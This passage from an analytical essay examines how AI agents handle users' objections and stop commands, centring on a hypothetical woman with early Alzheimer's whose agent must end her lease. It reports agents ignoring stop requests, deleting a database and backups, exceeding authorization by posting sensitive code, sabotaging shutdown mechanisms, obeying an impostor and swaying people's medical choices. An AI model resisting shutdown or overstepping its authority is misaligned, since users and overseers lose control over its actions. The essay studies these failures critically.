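| Retraction | 85 | 50 | 32 | 21 |

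The agents did take in many of the changes. For revisions, success depended almost entirely on the user's message. Opus completed 4 tasks without it and 89 with it. The retraction results are harder to interpret because Opus completed 50 tasks without being told that the user had dropped a condition, even though the researchers meant every message to be essential. The extra condition may have made little difference in those tasks.

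Even Opus failed on nearly half the tasks, but some of those failures may have come from the task itself rather than the interruption. The study can't separate the two because no run began with the full and correct request. Some failures clearly came from the interruption. In one, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. An agent can acknowledge a message like this and still not act on it.

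Timing also matters, because many objections come when the work is well under way. Opus succeeded on 47 percent of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57 percent when it came four-fifths through. Zou and colleagues report that weaker models do worse when the message comes later, which they attribute to outdated assumptions that are hard to undo. That explanation is plausible, but their results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical to the last decimal at three of the four interruption points, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

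All six models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since, so the success rates are likely out of date. The study also didn't test a message like Yue's, because nobody in it told an agent to stop altogether. Each retraction dropped one detail of a task that the user still wanted done.

### Reports of failed stops

The best evidence on failed stops is a collection of incidents. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could count under more than one. In 42 incidents, somebody recognized a problem and tried to stop the system or hand over to a human, but did not regain control.

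In 25 of the 42 cases, the system had little autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each exchange. For example, users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it continued its sexual advances after they had rejected them. In the other 17, including Yue's, the system worked largely by itself. In another of these, an Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff were trying to stop it.

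These counts come from published reports, so they can't show how often agents fail to stop. An agent that stops when its user asks rarely makes the news. Failed stops make up about 6 percent of the low-autonomy incidents and 7 percent of the high-autonomy ones, and a gap that small could easily come from what journalists chose to cover.

A more common problem with autonomous agents was that nobody had time to object. The researchers found 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for a stop command to help even if the agent reliably obeyed it.

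Users also have to notice what an agent is doing before they can object. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about different failures. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Mrs Cornel similarly could not object to the sedative in her coffee because she didn't know it was there, though in her case Arends had hidden it on purpose.

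### Going beyond what the user allowed

Yue's agent also broke her original condition before she objected. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examines this kind of failure. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and turned them into 286 test tasks. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but doesn't authorize it to post there. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

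The researchers did not block the agent from overstepping, but they made sure it could finish every task without doing so. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks for running agents. The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs, from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3 in its worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high).

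Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built their test tasks from known failures and added pressures to overstep, so the rate for ordinary errands is probably lower. The rate may also have changed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer flagship models by December 2026.

Some of the pressures resemble problems with directives. In one task type, an old instruction still seems to apply, but the agent could find out that circumstances have changed. In another, a standing setting conflicts with what the user asks for now. A third recreates Yue's situation, where there is so much material that the agent may lose an early condition. The 19.2 percent figure combines all the pressures, so it doesn't show how agents handle any one of them.

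Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 percent of the rest. Asking may help, or agents may ask more in tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. An agent both contacted the user and overstepped in 313 runs, and in 214 of those it made contact only after it had first overstepped.

The user in these tests was another language model with a fixed intention. It replied only when the agent contacted it and never interrupted to object. The study therefore shows how well agents keep to an instruction without supervision, which matters for anyone who leaves instructions for a time when she can't oversee how they're followed.

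### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also publish rules for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that the main method for resolving conflicts is to rank instructions by source. Instructions can come from OpenAI, an application's developer or the user, and the model should follow the letter and spirit of the instruction with more authority.

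That ranking doesn't help when both instructions come from the same person. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes how an earlier version of the rules broke such ties. Explicit instructions took priority over implicit ones, and after that, later ones over earlier ones. Under those rules, a user who types "stop" overrides her own earlier request. When OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026, it asked models to serve what people value and to treat their instructions as usually the best indication of that.

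No such rule would have saved Yue's emails by itself, because a model can rank only the instructions still in its context. But it is sensible to follow the later instruction from someone like her, as doctors do when a patient with capacity contradicts her directive.

The order of two instructions doesn't show whether the person had capacity when she gave the second. Yue was competent, and the simulated users in the two experiments had clear and consistent aims. Wang and colleagues include a man with cognitive impairment who died trying to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real, but he believed the chatbot and was not trying to stop it. The evidence so far is therefore about whether an agent can recognize an objection and act on it, not how it would treat one from a person with dementia.

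## What should an AI agent do when a person losing capacity resists her earlier instruction?

One study close to this question is about resuscitation. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (December 2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues described a prototype agent for advance care planning, built in Singapore on an OpenAI model. They asked 15 people to train it to decide for them if they ever lost capacity. All were 40 or older, and most had a close relative or friend with a life-limiting illness.

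Each participant told the agent what mattered to them in daily life, what they wanted care to achieve, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and chose whether they would want CPR in each. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after choosing, and could correct it before the next scenario.

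Participants agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 percent, but in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasons. The agent therefore matched only 56 of the 75 original choices. A fixed rule of CPR in the two milder scenarios and no CPR in the other three would have matched 53. The nine changes of mind are also a little worrying. These participants were competent adults who could weigh the reasons, and someone in the early stages of dementia might be just as open to persuasion but less able to tell whether the reasons were good.

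In the discussions afterwards, some participants wanted the agent to defend what they had said while lucid. One woman hoped her doctor would follow her wishes whatever her family felt, and another said she would trust the agent's decision over a doctor's. A man recalled panicking in his mother's last hours and telling the doctor the opposite of what she had wanted. Others wanted a person to sign off. One man thought decisions about life support were too painful for a bot to make, and a woman who trusted the agent because she had trained it still wanted somebody to witness the process. People moved between these positions as they talked. Sim and colleagues prefer a middle role for the agent, as an "advocate" that restates and argues for the person's wishes while humans keep oversight.

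The people who might object in these scenarios were relatives and doctors, never the patient herself. One participant noticed that none of the scenarios involved dementia. Defending a patient's lucid wishes against a panicking son is an attractive idea, but it is less attractive when the patient is the one who now opposes them.

For *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people storyboards about agents in the home. Healthy older adults wanted to control the agent. Those with memory problems wanted it to be more active and to speak for them once they couldn't, and a 70-year-old woman thought it should be in her legal paperwork. Several caregivers wanted to make the final decisions themselves. So a woman who writes an instruction, the same woman three years later, and her daughter could each expect to control the same agent. The participants with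 memory problems were still well enough to consent to the study, so they too were guessing what they would want later. Chang and colleagues warn that such guesses may be wrong.

Many older people want to be able to switch an agent off, according to research reviewed in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025). But the paper also describes a view that people exercise autonomy by delegating a task to someone who can carry out their decision. A person who instructs an agent and later tries to stop it can therefore appeal to autonomy both times.

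### Ruth's lease

Suppose Ruth is 79, has early Alzheimer's disease, and lives alone in a rented apartment. While she has capacity, she writes an instruction for her AI agent, which can use her email and bank account. Once the police have had to bring her home and she has had a kitchen fire, the agent is to end her lease and accept a place at a care home she has visited and liked. Eighteen months later, both things have happened, and the care home has a room it will hold for two weeks. When the agent tells her it is about to write to the landlord, she says, "I'm not going anywhere. I'm staying here."

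If Ruth still has the capacity to decide where to live, she has changed her mind and the agent should stop. Suppose instead that she has lost it. What the agent should do then depends on whose approach its designers copy. (They would be stretching all of them, since the philosophers were writing about medical treatment and the courts were ruling on euthanasia and feeding.)

An agent that followed Dworkin would send the letter. In his view, Ruth decided how she wanted this part of her life to go while she was still able to decide, and her protest doesn't cancel that decision. His argument is strongest if she had a serious reason, such as not wanting her daughter to give up a career to look after her. It is weaker if she only thought a care home would be convenient, because the instruction then has less to do with how she wanted her life as a whole to go.

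Jaworska would want to know whether Ruth values staying or merely prefers it. If she says, "I look in on the old man next door, and I won't leave him on his own," she is probably expressing something she still values, and the agent should help her live by it, perhaps by booking a carer and ordering a stove that switches itself off. If she says she doesn't like the soup at the care home, she is expressing a preference, and the agent should give her earlier instruction more weight.

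Dresser would have the agent consider Ruth as she is now. If she is frightened at night and can't cook safely, her present interests may favor the care home even if she had never written anything. Dworkin's agent and Dresser's would then both arrange the move, but they would disagree if Ruth were cheerful and reasonably safe where she is.

Under the Dutch Supreme Court's approach, what Ruth says now is evidence about whether she is in the situation she described earlier. For example, the police may have driven her home because she had missed the last bus. The Court also required present suffering, not just a prediction of it. The nearest equivalent for Ruth is that living at home has already become dangerous or miserable. If two independent experts confirmed this, the agent could go ahead despite her objection.

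Under Judge Crain's approach in Oregon, the decision would depend on the wording of Ruth's instruction and on legal authority. If the free room is in a sister home across town, the instruction doesn't cover it. Even if the instruction does cover the room, someone must have the legal power to end her lease. If either condition isn't met, she stays, however certain her daughter is that Ruth would have hated this before she began losing capacity.

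The simplest design is an agent that always stops when its user objects. In Ruth's case, it would send nothing, the room would go to the next person on the list, and she would stay at home, where she could still use the stove.

### Stopping every time, or overruling her

Ruth may have written the instruction because she expected to refuse. Several people with memory problems told Chang and colleagues that they might not notice their own decline and would want the agent to alert them and their families. If Ruth had the same concern, a rule that the agent must always stop when she objects defeats her instruction in the situation she wrote it for. She couldn't fix this by adding "even if I say no", because the rule would override those words too.

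The alternative is to let the agent follow the earlier instruction if it finds that she lacks capacity, but most of the people it overruled could then be competent, even if it usually judged capacity correctly. Suppose a million older users each contradict an earlier instruction, 2 percent of them lack capacity for the decision, and the agent classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It would overrule 19,000 of the 20,000 who lack capacity and 49,000 of the 980,000 who have it. Nearly three-quarters of the people it overruled would be competent adults who had changed their minds.

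A better classifier would reduce that share but leave two other problems. A son who wanted his mother's apartment could feed the agent examples of her confusion until it disregarded what she said. The agent might also treat Ruth's protest as a symptom, reasoning that the sensible woman who wrote the instruction would have agreed to go. Her objection would then count for less the more firmly she made it.

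So somebody or something outside the agent has to decide whether her "no" counts. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, considers how the law should arrange this for AI systems in general. Perez argues that building a stop button isn't enough, and that the law must also settle who may use it, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts in deciding.

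Perez starts with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. Yet in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. An unnecessary emergency stop can also injure riders. A chemical plant is harder to stop because an abrupt halt can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, so operators must shut the plant down in a set order.

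Ruth's move, like the chemical plant, may not be safe to halt partway. If the agent has already given notice to her landlord when she objects, and it simply stops before accepting the room at the care home, she will soon have neither an apartment nor the room. Stopping safely means getting her back to a position where she has somewhere to live.

Perez wants the stop mechanism to work independently of the agent. In experiments Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 percent of runs. Most resisted more when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that outrank what a user types. Giving a system with that tendency an approved reason to ignore its user would be unwise. But an agent that obeys anybody is also dangerous. For example, one agent handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger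 who had changed his display name to the owner's. Perez therefore recommends that a separate system check whether the person giving a stop command is entitled to give it, and that the agent have no say in whether a valid command binds it.

This deals with impostors, but everyone knows who Ruth is. The dispute is about whether she still has authority over an instruction she wrote herself.

In 2026, AI companies, government institutes and academics who had met in Singapore set out ten principles for managing agents. One of them, interruptibility, requires that human operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the controls. Developers should build these controls outside the agent's own reasoning and include mild interventions, such as slowing the agent down, as well as shutting it off. Whoever controls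 the environment where the agent runs should undo its effects where necessary. But the principle leaves the same gap, because Ruth, her daughter and the company that runs the agent might all count as operators, and it doesn't settle which of them prevails.

One rule would separate pausing from cancelling. It fits both Perez's recommendations and the Singapore principle, though neither contains it. Ruth can pause the agent at any time without a capacity test. Her pause leaves the instruction in place, and a person then has to decide, by a fixed date, whether the agent may resume. Almost anyone close to her could be allowed to pause it, because a mistaken pause usually does little harm, but very few people should be able to order it to resume. The Belgian draft on euthanasia treats resistance in a similar way. In the threshold formula, a pause reduces the harm of wrongly halting, so it makes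 sense even when there is only a small chance that Ruth's objection should prevail.

Pausing is somewhat risky, because the room is available for only two weeks and the stove is still a danger. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is stopped. Ruth would benefit from a similar arrangement, in which her agent could keep protecting her during the pause without deciding the question. For example, it could ask the care home for more time and book someone to cook with her in the evenings.

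### Six lessons from the cases

None of the courts in these cases ruled on software, so every conclusion drawn from them about Ruth's agent is an inference. A few of these inferences also have some support from people who write about agents.

First, a directive can permit an action without requiring it. Under Dutch law, Arends was allowed but not obliged to carry out Mrs Cornel's request, and could have declined at any point before the injection. Ordinary automation has no such discretion, because the program runs as soon as its conditions are met. When the two events occur, Ruth's agent should alert the people who will decide whether to proceed, rather than start on its own. Nothing in the work on agents requires this, and Ruth might reasonably object that she had asked the agent to end her lease, not to consult others about it.

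When the wording is unclear, a person should interpret it. Mrs Cornel had asked for euthanasia "when I myself think the time is ripe", and the bodies that ruled on her death disagreed about whether her directive was clear enough. A language model could have produced a plausible reading without the geriatrician's letter that prosecutors later found, and probably one for the other side too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes governing agents through clauses that a responsible person writes in advance, concedes that such a clause can omit something that turns out to matter. Nora Harris's directive had this defect, because it covered feeding tubes but not spoon-feeding. Ruth's instruction mentions the police, so someone will have to decide whether it applies if a neighbor brings her home instead.

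Ruth might try to avoid the problem by telling the agent to ask her first. The participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) chose this for most of the standing rules they wrote. When the agent asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. For someone losing capacity, "ask me first" also puts the decision off until she may be unable to make it. Mrs Cornel's second directive had much the same effect.

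The cases also suggest that whoever carries out an instruction should not be the only judge of capacity. The Dutch Supreme Court left that judgment largely to the doctor who wants to proceed. But the geriatrician who talked to Mrs W, the Jehovah's Witness, changed his mind about her capacity, so an agent should not decide whether Ruth has capacity from a few remarks about a lease. Perez supports this by holding that an agent should have no say in whether a valid command binds it. Extending that view to capacity is an inference, but a small one, because finding that Ruth lacks capacity amounts to finding that her command doesn't bind. The agent can still report what it has noticed, such as six calls to the bank about the same bill.

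The fourth lesson is that the agent should record Ruth's objections and do nothing to prevent them. Arends hid the sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee partly because she expected her to refuse it. An agent with access to Ruth's inbox could keep her from objecting without anyone intending it, for example by writing to the landlord overnight and filing his reply where she never looks. It should tell her about each step beforehand, in words she can follow, and record her exact answers. "I'm staying here" carries more weight if she says it on ten different days. Perez recommends keeping essential records where the agent cannot alter them, and Quebec already requires written records of a patient's resistance.

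Repeating bad news to someone who keeps forgetting it can be cruel, so a person who knows Ruth should choose when and how to tell her about the move. That person should still tell her, because she can't object to something she has never heard of.

Irreversible steps need an independent review before anyone takes them. The Dutch committee reviewed Arends's decision after her patient was dead, and Bill Harris gave up on an appeal that his wife would probably not have lived to see decided. Perez suggests that for some actions the law should require a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect, so that an authorized person can still intervene. Such a delay is easier to arrange for Ruth's move than for a lethal injection. She could spend two weeks at the care home while the agent keeps paying her rent, and the letter to the landlord could wait until someone has seen how she gets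 on there. The stay would also test her earlier prediction that she would like the place, whereas a prediction about being dead can't be tested. She may refuse the trial stay too, but the reviewer would then be deciding only whether she should spend two weeks there, not the rest of her life.

Finally, the law may forbid an agent from carrying out the instruction. Oregon law did not let Bill Harris refuse ordinary food for his wife. Ruth's agent has her passwords, but they don't give anyone the legal authority to end the lease of a tenant who objects, or to keep her in a care home against her will. Sim and colleagues point out that an agent could serve as a legal proxy only if the law changed to recognize it. Ruth needs to know this when she writes the instruction, while she can still give her daughter the necessary powers. Nora Harris signed her directive in 2009, but the court did not explain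 its limits until 2016, when she could no longer rewrite it.

### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

Moving to a care home is much less final than dying, so a mistake in either direction is usually easier to repair. But if an agent wrongly stops arranging the move, another kitchen fire could kill Ruth's neighbors, who had no part in her instruction or her change of mind. The Dutch doctor would not have put other people at risk by stopping. The neighbors' safety may justify moving Ruth, or at least removing the stove, whatever one thinks about precedent autonomy. Anyone who relies on that reason should say so and not present it as respect for her earlier wishes.

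Doctors also provide safeguards that agents lack. A doctor who is reluctant to give a lethal injection can decline, as the signers of the 2017 Dutch advertisement said they would, and one who goes ahead has to answer for it, as Arends did. An agent has no license to lose, and if a company writes a bad rule about confused users, every copy of the agent will apply it, whereas doctors deciding separately would make different mistakes.

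An agent might have a better record of a person's reasoning than a doctor does. Arends had two short texts by a woman she first met when that woman no longer knew what euthanasia was. Ruth's agent may have eighteen months of conversations in which she explained why she wanted to move, hesitated, or confirmed the plan after visiting a friend in the same home. Sim and colleagues suggest that an advocate could replay a person's reasoning when others later challenge the decision, and a reviewer would surely want to hear Ruth's. But the agent may also have helped her reach that decision. If it can change a competent person's mind about CPR in nine of 75 cases, a reviewer should check whether the care home was originally Ruth's idea.

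The hardest problem for any rule that relies on human review is finding a reviewer. Several of the people Sim and colleagues recruited couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them, and such people have the most reason to want an agent. If Ruth has no daughter and nobody else steps in, the pause never ends, and the agent in effect follows the rule of always stopping. A public guardian or paid professional could act as reviewer but would start out knowing almost nothing about her, so the agent's records and a visit to the apartment would be especially valuable. Where no such service exists, someone in Ruth's position can still write the instruction, but she should not count on anyone being able to carry it out once she objects.
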